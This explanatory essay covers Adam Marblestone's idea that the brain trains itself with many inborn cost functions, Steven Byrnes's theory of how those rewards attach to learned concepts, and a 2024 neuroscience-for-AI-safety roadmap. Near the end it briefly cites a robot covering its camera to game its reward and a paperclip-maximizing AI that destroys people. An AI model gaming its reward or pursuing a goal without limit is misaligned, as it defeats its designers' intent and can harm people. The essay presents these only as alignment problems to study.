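# Adam Marblestone on the brain's reward functions and AI safety

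## Marblestone and the 2016 hypothesis that the brain has many cost functions

Adam Marblestone is a neuroscientist and technologist who argues that evolution built many specific training signals into the brain, and that AI researchers could learn from finding them. He connects this idea to alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. If neuroscientists could identify the inborn signals that lead people to care about one another, engineers might be able to model a machine's training signals on them. The hypothesis about the brain appeared in a 2016 paper. Its connection to alignment came later, through the theory of Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who divides the brain into a part that learns and a part that steers the learning, and through a 2024 roadmap on neuroscience for AI safety that Marblestone co-wrote.

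Marblestone earned his doctorate at Harvard under the geneticist George Church, and by 2016 he was working in the Synthetic Neurobiology Group at the MIT Media Lab. He was later a research scientist on Google DeepMind's neuroscience team. He now runs Convergent Research, which sets up Focused Research Organizations. These are time-limited non-profit teams, run like start-ups, that each build one scientific tool or dataset. In *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also credits him with work on brain-computer interfaces, quantum computing, nanotechnology and formal mathematics.

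### Architecture, learning rule and cost function

An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The architecture is the plan of the network: how many units there are and which of them connect. The cost function, or loss function, is a measure of error that the system changes itself to reduce. For a program that sorts photographs, it might be the distance between the program's guesses and the correct labels. The learning rule turns that error into changes in the weights, and the usual one is gradient descent:

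w ← w − η ∂C/∂w

Here w is a weight, C is the cost, and ∂C/∂w is the rate at which the cost rises as w increases. The rule takes a small step, lowering w if a larger w would increase the cost and raising it if a larger w would reduce the cost. The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. Repeating this for every weight over many examples brings the cost down. Nothing in the rule is specific to photographs, so the same rule and the same starting network will produce quite different trained networks under different cost functions.

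A reward function does a similar job with less information. It scores what happens to a learner, which then learns to do what scores well. A labelled photograph yields an error for every output unit, whereas a reward is a single number that does not show which outputs were wrong or in which direction. The learner also usually has no formula for the reward that it could differentiate, so it has to try variations and see what reward each one gets.

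### The three hypotheses

In "The atoms of neural computation" (2014), Marblestone and his co-authors had started from the brain's circuits. They suggested that different circuits in the cortex might perform different computations, even though the cortex has the same six-layered layout almost everywhere. Some people infer from this layout that the whole cortex runs one algorithm, but Marblestone and his co-authors thought it might be only a shared interface for communication. Understanding the brain would then mean listing the different computations.

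In slides for a Stanford course, Marblestone (2017) labelled this framework "outdated" and quoted an objection to it from Greg Wayne of DeepMind. Wayne pointed out that structure is a poor guide to function in artificial networks, because the same network can be trained for many uses. A network's cost function is a better predictor of what it will compute than its wiring is. Wayne had by then co-authored *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (Marblestone, Wayne and Kording, 2016), which put forward three hypotheses.

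One hypothesis is that the brain optimizes cost functions. The neurons in an area can change their own properties, such as the strength of their synapses, to get better at the role that the cost function defines for them. This claim could easily be empty, since almost any process can be described as an optimization, and physicists describe even a falling stone that way. Marblestone and colleagues accept this point and make a stronger claim, that the brain has physical machinery for generating particular cost functions, routing them to particular networks and adjusting those networks efficiently.

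The paper's distinctive hypothesis is that these cost functions differ between brain areas and change over development. One area might reduce movement errors while another reduces surprise at visual input, and one area might compute the cost function for another. One argument for this is that a genome may need far less information to specify a cost function from which an animal can quickly learn a solution than to specify the solution itself. Another is that a general-purpose learner, however powerful, has no particular reason to learn what an animal needs when the animal needs it.

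The remaining hypothesis is that optimization runs inside specialized structures. According to the authors, the hippocampus rapidly stores memories, the thalamus routes information, the basal ganglia select actions, and the cerebellum quickly corrects movement. The main circuits of the basal ganglia go back more than 500 million years, to an ancestor shared with the lamprey, and the authors suggest that the cortex may have evolved as a trainable resource for such older structures to direct.

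The 2016 position keeps much of the 2014 one, including specialized circuits, but relies on cost functions for much of its explanation. Marblestone and his coauthors also speculate that if the brain separates its learning rule from its cost functions, as engineers do, evolution could help the whole cortex by improving the rule, or adjust only one area by changing one cost function. They leave open where in the tissue such a separation would lie.

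### The credit assignment problem

All this depends on credit assignment, which means working out how much each connection in a network contributed to an error so that the connection can change accordingly. This is hard in a network with many layers, because a connection near the input affects the result only through the later layers. A network of 1,000 neurons with 1,000 incoming connections each has a million weights to adjust.

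The simplest method is to nudge one weight while the others stay fixed, run the network again, and adjust that weight according to whether the cost fell. This works, but a single round of adjustments takes about a million runs.

Marblestone and colleagues note that a network learns at about the same rate, per run, when every weight is nudged at once as when one weight is changed at a time. Nudging them all yields only one number, the change in total cost, which mixes the effect of any one weight with the effects of the 999,999 others. The learner has to average over a great many trials to isolate that effect.

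Nudging the activity of neurons instead of the strength of connections helps, because a connection affects the rest of the network only through the neuron it feeds. The noise in the estimate then grows with the number of neurons, here 1,000, rather than with the million connections. Larger networks still have noisier estimates, so they still learn slowly.

Backpropagation, the standard method in machine learning, avoids the guessing. It starts from the error at the output and calculates the error at each earlier layer from the one above:

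e(l) = f′(l) · Wᵀ e(l+1)

Here e(l+1) is the error at the upper layer, Wᵀ is the table of forward weights applied in reverse, and f′(l) is how sharply each neuron in the lower layer was responding to its input. Each weight's derivative is the sending neuron's activity multiplied by the receiving neuron's error. One forward pass and one backward pass give all million derivatives, and for a given example they contain no noise, whatever the size of the network.

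The slow methods do have biology on their side. They need only local activity and one global signal, and the brain has chemicals such as dopamine that spread widely enough to serve. Backpropagation seems to need feedback connections that exactly mirror the forward ones, and neuroscientists long thought it implausible for that reason among others. Marblestone and colleagues answer with a collection of substitutes:

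- In feedback alignment, fixed random connections replace Wᵀ. The forward weights gradually adapt until the random feedback carries useful information, and on a variety of tasks this works nearly as well as backpropagation, provided that forward and feedback connections roughly agree in sign and something keeps synaptic strengths in bounds.
- In a scheme from Randall O'Reilly, the network first produces its own answer and then settles into a state consistent with the correct one. Each synapse compares its activity early and late in the settling, and changes so that the early phase comes to resemble the late one.
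- Geoffrey Hinton proposed that a neuron's firing rate could carry its activity while the change in that rate carries its error.
- A neuron might also keep the two apart in space, with its activity in the cell body and its error in the dendrites, the branches that receive input.

These were mostly theoretical constructions, and the authors called them preliminary. In his slides a year later, Marblestone said more bluntly that nobody had any idea whether the brain can do backpropagation, but that there was also no reason to think it cannot.

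Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) later tested the proposal about dendrites directly in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*. Nobody knows what a single neuron contributes to an ordinary skill, so nobody knows which direction its error signal should have. The team avoided this problem by defining the reward function themselves. In each mouse, they picked two intermingled groups of four or five cortical neurons and linked them to a screen. Activity in one group turned a striped pattern towards a target angle, activity in the other turned it away, and reaching the target earned a reward. All six mice learned the task.

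The researchers measured activity near the cell bodies and in the dendrites, and looked for moments when a dendrite responded more or less than expected from the activity near its cell body. While the error was shrinking, the dendrites of the helpful neurons responded more strongly than while it was growing, and the dendrites of the unhelpful neurons did the reverse. An error signal broadcast to all the neurons would have shifted both groups in the same direction. When the team used light to activate inhibitory cells that quieten the dendrites, these signals vanished and learning broke down. *Nature* published the study in February 2026, and its senior author, Mark Harnett, told MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences that it was the first biological evidence of neuron-specific instruction in the cortex.

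This supports the claim that the brain can assign credit finely, but it doesn't show that the brain uses backpropagation. The dendritic signals followed the change in the error, whereas classical backpropagation sends the error itself. Francioni and colleagues also leave open where the signals come from, and whether they alter synapses or only take part in moment-to-moment computation. The light treatment reduced the neurons' activity in general, which makes the failure to learn harder to interpret. Because the experimenters supplied the reward function, the result is not evidence for or against evolution having supplied many of its own. *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning*, a modelling paper, shows that the mechanism could work in principle. Its simulated neurons computed errors in their dendrites as the difference between excitation from higher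 layers and local inhibition, and the network learned across several layers.

### Bootstrapping

Even an efficient learning rule needs an error to reduce, and infants don't get labeled data. The brain could learn much through unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in raw input, for instance by predicting what comes next. But Marblestone and colleagues argue that such learning will miss things that are statistically faint yet matter a great deal to the animal. They propose bootstrapping, in which a crude inborn detector supplies the training signal for a better, learned detector, which can then help train the next.

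Their main example is face recognition. An inborn circuit could respond to two dark dots above a horizontal line, a pattern that attracts babies from birth. The circuit would also respond to some things that are not faces, but it would pick out many moments when a face is probably in view, and an area of cortex could use those moments to learn what faces look like. Later, under a different cost function, the same area would learn to tell important expressions apart, using error signals from parts of the brain that deal with social reward.

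Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman had already built a working example for hands in 2012, a computer model that learned from ordinary video without labels. Its one built-in cue for hands was the "mover" event, in which something moving touches a stationary object and sets it in motion. In an infant's surroundings, the moving thing is usually a hand. The model used image patches from these events to learn to recognize hands by their appearance and their position relative to the body, even when the hands were not moving anything.

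The model next learned to detect the direction of gaze. People tend to look at an object as they take hold of it, so at each mover event the model extracted an image of the person's face and learned to associate it with the direction from the face to the point of contact. Given a new face, it could then estimate where the person was looking. The Weizmann Institute's *From Innate Biases to Complex Visual Concepts* describes its accuracy as approaching that of adults under similar conditions.

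In the model, a learner can become better than the detector that trains it because later detectors use different evidence. The model uses motion to train a detector of appearance, then uses appearance and body position to correct each other. The combination ends up better than any of the cues it started from.

None of this shows that infants learn the same way. Zohary, Harari and colleagues, including Ullman, provide some evidence on that in *Gaze following requires early visual experience* (2022). They tested Ethiopian children who had grown up with dense cataracts and had surgery at about eleven on average. Before surgery, the children could make out which way a head was turned, but not the position of the pupils. In the test, a face on a screen turned its head or its eyes to one side, and then a balloon appeared on that side or the other for the child to touch. The late-treated children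 were 60 milliseconds faster when the balloon appeared on the side the head had turned to. When the eyes had turned, the difference was 1.5 milliseconds, which was not statistically significant. The difference for the eyes was 52 milliseconds in sighted children who saw blurred images and 40 in children who had surgery in infancy.

This fits the model well, since heavy blur leaves enough information to learn from heads but too little to learn from eyes. The late-treated children also looked at eyes less, even once they could see them, so they may have missed the examples they needed to learn from. But we would expect much the same result if there were a general early window for visual learning, and Zohary and colleagues examined the detection of mover events only in their simulations, not in the children. Marblestone and colleagues suggest that bootstrapping may also extend to imitation,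 moral evaluation and understanding stories, though for stories they list possibilities without offering a working model.

### How to test the hypotheses

The 2016 paper proposes several ways to test whether a brain area optimizes a cost function. Researchers can train an artificial network on a candidate cost function and compare its units with recorded neurons. They could also track many synapses at once and check that the changes mostly reduce the cost instead of leaving it unchanged, though in 2016 nobody could record enough synapses to try. They can disturb a trained circuit and see whether it returns to its earlier optimum. If they knew which connections deliver errors, they could also stimulate those connections to impose a cost function of their own. The mouse experiment came close to this last proposal, but used a screen and a reward instead of direct stimulation.

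It is harder to show that the brain has many cost functions and to identify them. One can construct a function that is reduced by any given pattern of neural activity, so finding one that fits the data proves very little. Marblestone and colleagues therefore want maps of the pathways that carry rewards and errors before anyone tries to infer cost functions from recordings. Their best precedent is the fruit fly, where about twenty types of dopamine neuron project to separate compartments of the mushroom body, a learning centre, and train separate odour classifiers there.

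If the hypothesis is right, each specialized structure should learn from its own kind of failure. When an animal misses something it should have detected, circuits for basic features should change if the features were inadequate, attention circuits if attention was in the wrong place, and memory circuits if the animal had failed to retain something important.

### The "bitter lesson"

Marblestone and his co-authors described their framework as a renewed argument against simple end-to-end training, in which one cost function trains a whole system. They expected machine learning to use more and more cost functions. Language models then made enormous progress by learning to predict the next word, with more data, more computing power and an architecture that owes little to the brain. In an essay for the magazine Asterisk, Marblestone recounts that by about 2020 many AI researchers had accepted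 what Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, called the "bitter lesson" in 2019. The lesson is that general methods with massive computation beat hand-crafted detail, whether or not the detail comes from the brain.

Marblestone replies that this progress covers two of the three ingredients. AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules, he writes, while training signals remain "deeply underexplored". He told Patel that machine learning tends to use mathematically simple cost functions. His personal hunch, he said, is that evolution may have produced something more like a long program, with different cost functions for different brain areas switching on at different stages. That might help to explain how people learn so much from so little data.

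Brains might instead need so little data because they draw inferences more flexibly, or because their architecture has assumptions built into it. Marblestone conceded in the same interview that these explanations are hard to separate while so much about the brain's learning rule and wiring remains unknown. Sutton's lesson also applies to cost functions, since an elaborate cost function is itself hand-crafted. To answer it on its own terms, someone would have to show that specific training signals give a general system something that scale does not, and a model that learns to recognize hands and gaze falls well short of that.

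But the success of language models is evidence about what AI needs in order to be capable, and the 2016 hypothesis is mainly about brains. It could be right about them even if engineers never used it. Scale also doesn't settle what a capable system should try to do, which is the part of the question that matters for alignment.

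## How inborn rewards could come to respond to learned ideas

The 2016 paper's best-developed examples start from things a newborn can pick out, such as two dark dots above a line. Adults also care about things that no inborn detector could recognize. In his interview with Patel on 30 December 2025, Marblestone imagined the AI researcher Yann LeCun listening and thinking that Marblestone had explained his theory badly. Marblestone said he would feel ashamed and want to hide. The capacity for shame is plausibly inborn, since angering important members of one's group can be dangerous. But LeCun, scientists and podcasts did not exist when that capacity evolved. Some neurons in Marblestone's brain now represent "LeCun is annoyed with me", and they somehow set off an inborn response, although no gene could have specified in advance which neurons they would be.

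Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had told Patel in an earlier episode that he knew of no good theory of how evolution encodes high-level desires. Marblestone thinks that Steven Byrnes, a former physicist who works at the Astera Institute, has one. Byrnes gives his fullest account in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, a preprint that he also published as an online essay and last revised in May 2026. Marblestone endorses Byrnes's mechanism, connects it to his own idea of many cost functions, and has gathered evidence for it from cell atlases, flies and songbirds. He also calls it "very speculative" and, in Asterisk, "far from validated in its details".

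### The learning and steering subsystems

In *Two subsystems*, part of his series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, striatum, hippocampus, amygdala and cerebellum, and makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume. Its connections start out more or less random and become useful through learning within a lifetime. As it learns, it builds a world model, which is its knowledge of how the world works. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly inborn and produces drives, reflexes and the signals that train the learning subsystem.

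Byrnes compares the steering subsystem to business logic, the part of a program that implements specific rules, such as which tax form to attach for each state. A biological example of such a rule is "when cold, get goosebumps". On this view, a squirrel's cortex learns to bury nuts and a human's learns to seek status largely because their steering subsystems reward different things.

The steering subsystem needs its own sensory processing. A dark patch expanding overhead often means an incoming bird, so a mouse should run at once. The visual cortex might eventually learn to detect such patches, but the genome can't connect its neurons to an escape reflex, because it isn't determined in advance which neurons will learn to do this. The genome can instead connect the reflex to the superior colliculus, a mostly inborn visual area in the brainstem that detects simple patterns of shape and motion.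 A spider detector of this kind would also respond to centipedes, and would miss a spider that was sitting still.

The inborn system can therefore respond but has no concepts of its own, and the concepts in the learned system carry no labels it could use. Byrnes treats this as a version of the symbol grounding problem, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's name for the question of how symbols get connected to what they stand for. The puzzle depends on assuming that the cortex learns its concepts from scratch. If the concept of a high-status person had a fixed location in the brain, a gene could wire shame to it directly. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes grants that someone could reject the assumption because of this puzzle, though he doesn't think that is right.

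### From a flinch to the word "spider"

His solution is a learned circuit, which he calls a thought assessor, that predicts what one part of the steering subsystem is about to do. Marblestone explained it to Patel using the example of a spider. When something small and dark skitters towards you, the superior colliculus detects it and you flinch. A group of neurons, perhaps in the hypothalamus, is active whenever you flinch. Elsewhere, possibly in the amygdala, a thought assessor receives inputs from the world model and learns which of them tend to be active just before the flinch.

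A simple error-correcting rule is enough to show how this could work. The numbers here are only an illustration, and nobody has measured them in a brain. Suppose the thought assessor has two inputs, one active when you are thinking of a spider and the other when you are thinking of the kitchen. Its prediction, p, is the sum of the weights of the active inputs. After each event, every active input's weight changes:

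w ← w + 0.5 × (f − p)

Here f is 1 if you flinch and 0 if you don't. Both weights start at zero.

| Event | Prediction | Flinch | Error | Spider weight after | Kitchen weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider in the kitchen | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Kitchen, no spider | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Spider in the kitchen | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Kitchen, no spider | 0.38 | 0 | −0.38 | 0.63 | 0.19 |

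After the first event, the thought assessor associates the flinch as strongly with the kitchen as with the spider, and the later events correct this. If a friend in the garden then says there is a spider on your back, the word activates the concept of a spider in your world model, and the thought assessor predicts a flinch with a strength of 0.63, even though the superior colliculus has detected nothing. The thought assessor has never been trained on the word, but it can generalize because its input is a concept, which the word, a picture or a memory can all activate.

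The steering subsystem can then use the prediction in computing reward. Suppose fetching a jar of jam is worth 0.4 to you, but the jam is in a cellar you associate with spiders. If the steering subsystem subtracts the predicted flinch of 0.63, the plan scores 0.4 − 0.63 = −0.23, and you drop it. The thought assessor lets the reward function itself respond to a learned idea, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning could teach you to avoid the cellar only if going there had led to bad results.

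If your friend was joking and no spider appears, the rule should weaken the association, and after enough talk about spiders the word should have no effect. To address this problem, Byrnes proposes in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* that the steering subsystem can defer to the predictor, so that the prediction itself triggers the reaction. Then f equals p, the error is zero, and the weight doesn't change. This can preserve a groundless fear as easily as a useful one, so the theory also needs a way for the steering subsystem to override a prediction. Byrnes suggests, for example, that a child stops fearing a stranger partly because brainstem circuits detect that nothing bad has happened for a while.

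Deferring also lets the circuit predict further ahead. A simple predictor anticipates a signal by a fraction of a second, but *The "long-term predictor", and TD learning* describes how putting one in a closed loop could produce predictions such as "I'm likely to eat in the next 10 minutes". Byrnes relates this to temporal-difference learning, in which a learner corrects each prediction towards the next one without waiting for the final outcome.

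What the thought assessor learns also depends on attention. If you were daydreaming about a singer when the spider appeared, the rule as written would link the flinch to the singer. Byrnes proposes that the inborn detector also triggers an orienting reflex, which turns the eyes to the spider and forces the cortex to think about it. The steering subsystem could also switch off the thought assessor's learning whenever attention is elsewhere.

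Byrnes expects hundreds or thousands of thought assessors. One predicts how rewarding a thought is overall, while others predict particular reactions, such as crying, goosebumps or tasting salt. The separate predictions are useful because the value of an event can change suddenly. An animal that runs short of salt should seek out the salt it avoided the day before. It can do so at once if it can predict the taste of salt, but not if it has stored only a score for how good the salt used to be.

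### From spiders to shame

Shame before a scientist is harder to explain, because it depends on what someone else feels. Byrnes's proposal has several steps:

- Inborn detectors for faces, voices and the like turn on a signal in the steering subsystem that means roughly "I am thinking of another person". A thought assessor learns to predict this signal, so the person doesn't have to be in the room.
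- The signal briefly draws attention away from your own bodily feelings. The part of the world model that represents feelings then settles on whatever fits the rest of your thoughts, which are about the other person.
- A thought assessor that learned from your own displeasure now responds to theirs. Because the "another person" signal is on, the steering subsystem can treat the displeasure as belonging to someone else.
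- If you regard that person as a friend and not an enemy, their displeasure lowers your reward. The effect is larger when the encounter feels important.

This amounts to a drive for compassion. Byrnes argues that the same circuit makes you want admiration, because the inborn detectors respond most strongly when someone looks at you or calls out to you. At those moments the other person is usually thinking about you, so you learn to care especially about what they feel towards you. On this account, imagining LeCun's annoyance would hurt Marblestone because he has learned to represent it and because an encounter with LeCun feels important.

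Byrnes is much less sure of this than of the spider example. He describes the inborn detectors and the predictors as "rock-solid in my mind", and the particular social circuits as new, speculative and "oversimplified at best". For example, he doesn't know where the friend-or-enemy signal is, and guesses that it is in the medial hypothalamus. The shame example therefore shows what the theory has to explain and how it might do so, but it isn't evidence for the theory.

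### Prediction in the cortex

A thought assessor is only as good as the world model it draws on. To explain how the cortex builds one, Marblestone guesses that any cortical area can learn to predict any subset of its inputs from any other subset. He calls this omnidirectional inference and says much of his thinking here is close to LeCun's.

A language model, by contrast, learns only one kind of prediction:

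P(next word | all earlier words)

In Marblestone's account, the cortex would instead learn something like P(A | B), where A and B can be any two groups of variables and may be different each time. It could predict a sound from a sight, or the reverse. It could also predict what the steering subsystem is about to do, such as speed up the heart or trigger a laugh. It might even plan this way, by assuming a high reward and inferring which actions would have led to it.

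Marblestone's example is filling the gap in "the quick brown fox … the lazy dog", an unnatural task for a model that only predicts forwards. Such a model still implies an answer, because multiplying its successive predictions gives a probability for every complete sentence. But finding that answer exactly would mean comparing every possible filling, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 words there are ten billion ways to fill two blanks. Patel asked why engineers couldn't train a model to predict everything from everything, and Marblestone answered that this "may be the way". He also thinks the cortex might just be using a poor version of backpropagation to train something like a model of sight and sound together.

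He presents all this as one possibility and says that no one knows. Byrnes's mechanism doesn't depend on it. A thought assessor needs useful concepts as input, but the error-correcting rule works the same way however the cortex arrived at them.

### What fits in a genome

In the interview, Patel argued that the genome is too small for evolution to have passed on a trained network synapse by synapse, and Marblestone agreed. Patel put the human genome at three gigabytes, but its roughly three billion letters, at two bits each, come to only about 750 megabytes, which makes his argument stronger. The brain has something like 100 trillion synapses, and storing a single bit for each would take 12.5 terabytes, more than ten thousand times what the genome can hold. Marblestone added that much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain, since any cell needs genes for getting energy and disposing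 of waste.

A reward rule could take far less space, as the 2016 paper had suggested for cost functions. Patel imagined a thousand such rules, each one line of code. Marblestone added that thought assessors make the rules even more compact, because the genome doesn't have to describe every situation in which a spider matters. It only has to specify a crude detector, a reaction and a circuit that learns to predict the reaction using the world model.

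But the size of the genome doesn't show that evolution favored reward rules. A good architecture or learning rule is compact too, and Marblestone notes that the code for an eight-layer network is hardly longer than for a three-layer one. Genes can also produce a lot of specific wiring by repeating a few growth rules. When Patel asked how much of the genome goes into the steering subsystem, Marblestone had no estimate.

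### The cell atlases

If the steering subsystem contains many specific inborn circuits, it might also need many cell types. Marblestone reasons that for the genome to connect two neurons without learning, the neurons have to recognize each other, most likely by the proteins they carry. Neurons with different proteins are different cell types. The cortex would need fewer types because it could repeat one general plan and leave the details to learning.

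In 2023 several teams published atlases of the whole mouse brain. They measured which genes were active in each of millions of cells, sorted the cells into types by those patterns, and used other methods to locate the types in the tissue. They found thousands of types, with the greatest variety deep in the brain, in areas such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, although an earlier estimate had given the cortex alone as many as 1,000. The cortex, striatum, hippocampus and cerebellum had many more neurons but mostly repeated the same types.

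Fei Chen and Evan Macosko, who both work on such atlases, drew on these results in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026), a review posted as a preprint in February. They compared the number of neurons in each region of the mouse brain with the number of cell types there, and described the relation as a power law:

number of types = c × (number of neurons)ᵃ

They report that the exponent, a, is below 1 in the learning subsystem and above 1 in the steering subsystem. If the exponents were 0.5 and 1.2, for illustration, a learning region with ten times as many neurons would have about three times as many neuron types, and a steering region about sixteen times as many. With an exponent above 1, larger regions have fewer neurons of each type on average. One would expect this difference between the subsystems if steering regions grow by adding new circuits and learning regions grow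 by adding copies of old ones.

Several atlases agree, so the difference in variety looks solid, but the interpretation is less certain. Chen and Macosko thank Byrnes for the idea of the two subsystems, extensive discussions and help with the writing, and they thank Marblestone for helpful conversations, so their paper isn't an independent confirmation of the theory. They also proposed their explanation after the atlases were released, so these data can't serve as a test of it. Neither of their two lists includes the thalamus, which relays information to the cortex and is among the regions with the most variety.

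The larger problem is that researchers would be just as likely to find many cell types if these regions only ran reflexes and bodily functions. Chen and Macosko themselves give the example of swallowing, in which a brainstem circuit has to activate dozens of muscles in the right order and coordinate them with breathing so that food doesn't enter the airway. An animal needs hundreds of such routines, and each might require special cells without sending any training signal to the cortex. The cell counts support the claim that these regions contain a lot of inborn machinery, but not that much of it consists of reward functions. To show that, researchers would need to know how many of the cell types send signals to learning areas and how changing those signals affects learning.

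### Flies, songbirds and the hypothalamus

The fruit fly provides better evidence of training signals. The 2016 paper cited the fly's twenty or so types of dopamine neuron, which show that a brain can train many separate predictors at once. Byrnes notes that smells reach both the mushroom body, where this training happens, and the lateral horn, which handles inborn responses, so the fly seems to have the two sensory systems that his theory requires. But twenty is far fewer than hundreds or thousands, and the last common ancestor of flies and humans lived about 700 million years ago.

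Songbirds are relevant to another part of the theory, the claim that reward can depend on something learned. A young bird memorizes the song of an older tutor and practises it thousands of times. As Marblestone recounts in Asterisk, dopamine neurons signal whether a note came out closer to the tutor's song or further from it. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals. The bird's genes don't contain the tutor's song, so the reward must draw on a memory, and the bird's social situation changes how the reward uses that memory. Marblestone thinks the bird first builds something like a thought assessor for how well its song matches the tutor's. The experiments don't show that this happens, since a bird could compare its song with a stored template without learning to predict an inborn reaction.

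There is also good evidence that the hypothalamus and brainstem produce social drives. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and lead the animal to seek company, and David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech found one that combines an animal's internal drive with social contact to control mating. Chen and Macosko cite experiments in which stimulating particular cell groups in rodents produced thirst, itch, nausea or the experience of social isolation. They also cite human patients who felt despair or shame when doctors stimulated the midbrain or hypothalamus. These human cases suggest that shame has a source, or at least a trigger, in the steering subsystem, but they don't explain how the thought of an annoyed scientist, as in Marblestone's example, reaches that subsystem.

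Thought assessors are supposed to make that connection, and nobody has identified one directly in a mammal. Animals learn to anticipate a shock or a meal, but many theories explain that. Byrnes's more distinctive claim is that each of a great many inborn reactions trains its own separate predictor. He guesses that most of the predictors are small clusters of neurons in the amygdala and nearby parts of the extended striatum, and that their training signals arrive as dopamine. To confirm this, an experimenter would have to find cells that become active before one specific reaction, show that a signal from that reaction changes their connections, and show that their output affects reward.

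### Buzsáki's objection

György Buzsáki, a neuroscientist who studies brain rhythms, would object to the terms of this discussion. In Marblestone's summary, Buzsáki's book *The Brain from Inside Out* argues that people invented the concepts of psychology and AI, and that we have no reason to expect the brain to be organized around them. It argues that neuroscientists should instead find the brain's basic operations first and then name them. On this view, someone who looks for a reward function in the hypothalamus will probably find something to call by that name, even if the name describes it poorly.

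Marblestone told Patel that there was a case for Buzsáki's approach and that some research should follow it. He suggested simulating a tiny worm or a zebrafish in as much physical detail as possible and studying what it does without assuming any concepts from AI. But he thinks another large part of the effort should use AI's vocabulary, and he guesses that this will more or less work. One of his reasons is that artificial networks trained to recognize images predict activity in the visual system better than other models do. Another is that temporal-difference learning, which Sutton developed separately, matches how some dopamine neurons behave.

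Those are good precedents because researchers could compare both models with recordings from real neurons, but they don't show that every concept from AI will carry over. Temporal-difference learning became a convincing account of dopamine because it predicted when particular neurons would fire. Researchers have not yet derived and confirmed a prediction of that kind from the theory of thought assessors.

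## The 2024 roadmap "NeuroAI for AI Safety"

Byrnes's theory is one of many proposals for using the brain to make AI safer. Until November 2024, most of them circulated as blog posts, white papers and short talks. That month the Amaranth Foundation, a philanthropy that funds longevity and neuroscience research, released *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a long technical survey by Patrick Mineault, who works at the foundation, Zanichelli and colleagues, including Marblestone. The first version evaluated seven approaches. A revision in April 2025 added an eighth, which the neuroscientist Anthony Zador contributed.

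"NeuroAI for AI Safety" names the contributors to only two chapters, and Marblestone is not among them, so readers can't tell which passages express his own views. He has a stake in the recommendations because the roadmap suggests that Focused Research Organizations, which his organization sets up, could carry out some of the larger projects.

### Humans as a model

Mineault and colleagues argue that humans, the only known agents with general intelligence, already do much of what safety researchers want from machines. People cope with unfamiliar situations, explore safely, understand what a speaker means and cooperate. These abilities depend on how the brain is built and how it learns, so engineers might be able to copy what produces them.

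"NeuroAI for AI Safety" acknowledges that humans also fight wars, favor their own families and parties, and fall for manipulation. It therefore proposes to copy selected properties, such as reliable perception and the capacity to cooperate, rather than a whole person. This approach is reasonable for perception but weaker for motives. In Byrnes's sketch of compassion, a single circuit makes a friend's pain unpleasant and responds differently to an enemy's pain. An engineer who wanted only the first effect would have to know in some detail how the circuit works.

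The authors sort safety problems into three groups that DeepMind researchers proposed in 2018:

- **Specification** is the problem of telling a system what you actually want. A cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no dirt might cover its camera.
- **Robustness** means behaving sensibly when an input is unfamiliar or someone has tampered with it. In one example, a change too small for people to notice led an image classifier to label a chihuahua a microwave.
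- **Assurance** means being able to check that a system is working as intended, for instance by examining its internal computations.

Marblestone's idea of modeling a machine's training signals on inborn human ones is about specification. The table lists all eight approaches with the authors' judgments.

| Approach | What it would do | Problem | The authors' judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse-engineer sensory systems | Model how the brain perceives and copy what makes it reliable | Robustness | Good models of visual areas in mice and macaques look feasible; the direct route to robust AI looks narrow |
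| Embodied digital twins | Simulate a brain and body from recorded activity and behavior | All three, through simulation | Considerable progress likely; the safety benefit rests on assumptions that are hard to evaluate |
| Biophysically detailed models | Simulate a brain neuron by neuron from its wiring | All three, through simulation | Perhaps the most direct path to human-like AI, but it needs breakthroughs in measurement |
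| Better cognitive architectures | Build AI from modules modeled on human thought | Assurance, and simulation | Large potential payoff; expensive data, computing and engineering |
| Fine-tune AI on brain data | Train models to match human brain activity | Specification, robustness | Gains in vision; little work yet on language |
| Evolutionary curriculum (added in 2025) | Train AI in stages that follow evolution | Specification | More human-like errors expected; tests proposed but not yet run |
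| Infer the brain's loss functions | Find what the brain optimizes and reuse parts of it | Specification | Promising, but current methods can't identify the functions |
| Neuroscience methods for interpretability | Study artificial networks with tools made for brains | Assurance | A rich source of ideas, many of which AI researchers may already have absorbed |

### Inferring the brain's loss functions

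A loss function is attractive to copy because it doesn't depend on the hardware, so the same function could train neurons or chips. Mineault and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a thought experiment in which a powerful AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips turns everything into paperclips, including people. Many human rewards fade as we get more of them, as water does once we are no longer thirsty. A machine with such rewards would gain less from each additional paperclip.

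"NeuroAI for AI Safety" says this would probably prevent the catastrophe, but it would work only if the reward fell to zero or some other drive outweighed it. A machine that gains even a little from the next paperclip still has a reason to make it. The paper's own example of food shows the difficulty, since the reward for eating never fades completely, which some researchers blame for obesity. The authors also don't want to copy human rewards wholesale. They would leave out drives such as aggression and power-seeking, and think the right values for an AI system may differ from ours.

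To find the brain's loss functions, researchers could use a test proposed in the 2016 paper. They would train artificial networks on different loss functions and compare how well each network predicts recorded neural activity. If one loss function gives much better predictions, the brain may be using something like it.

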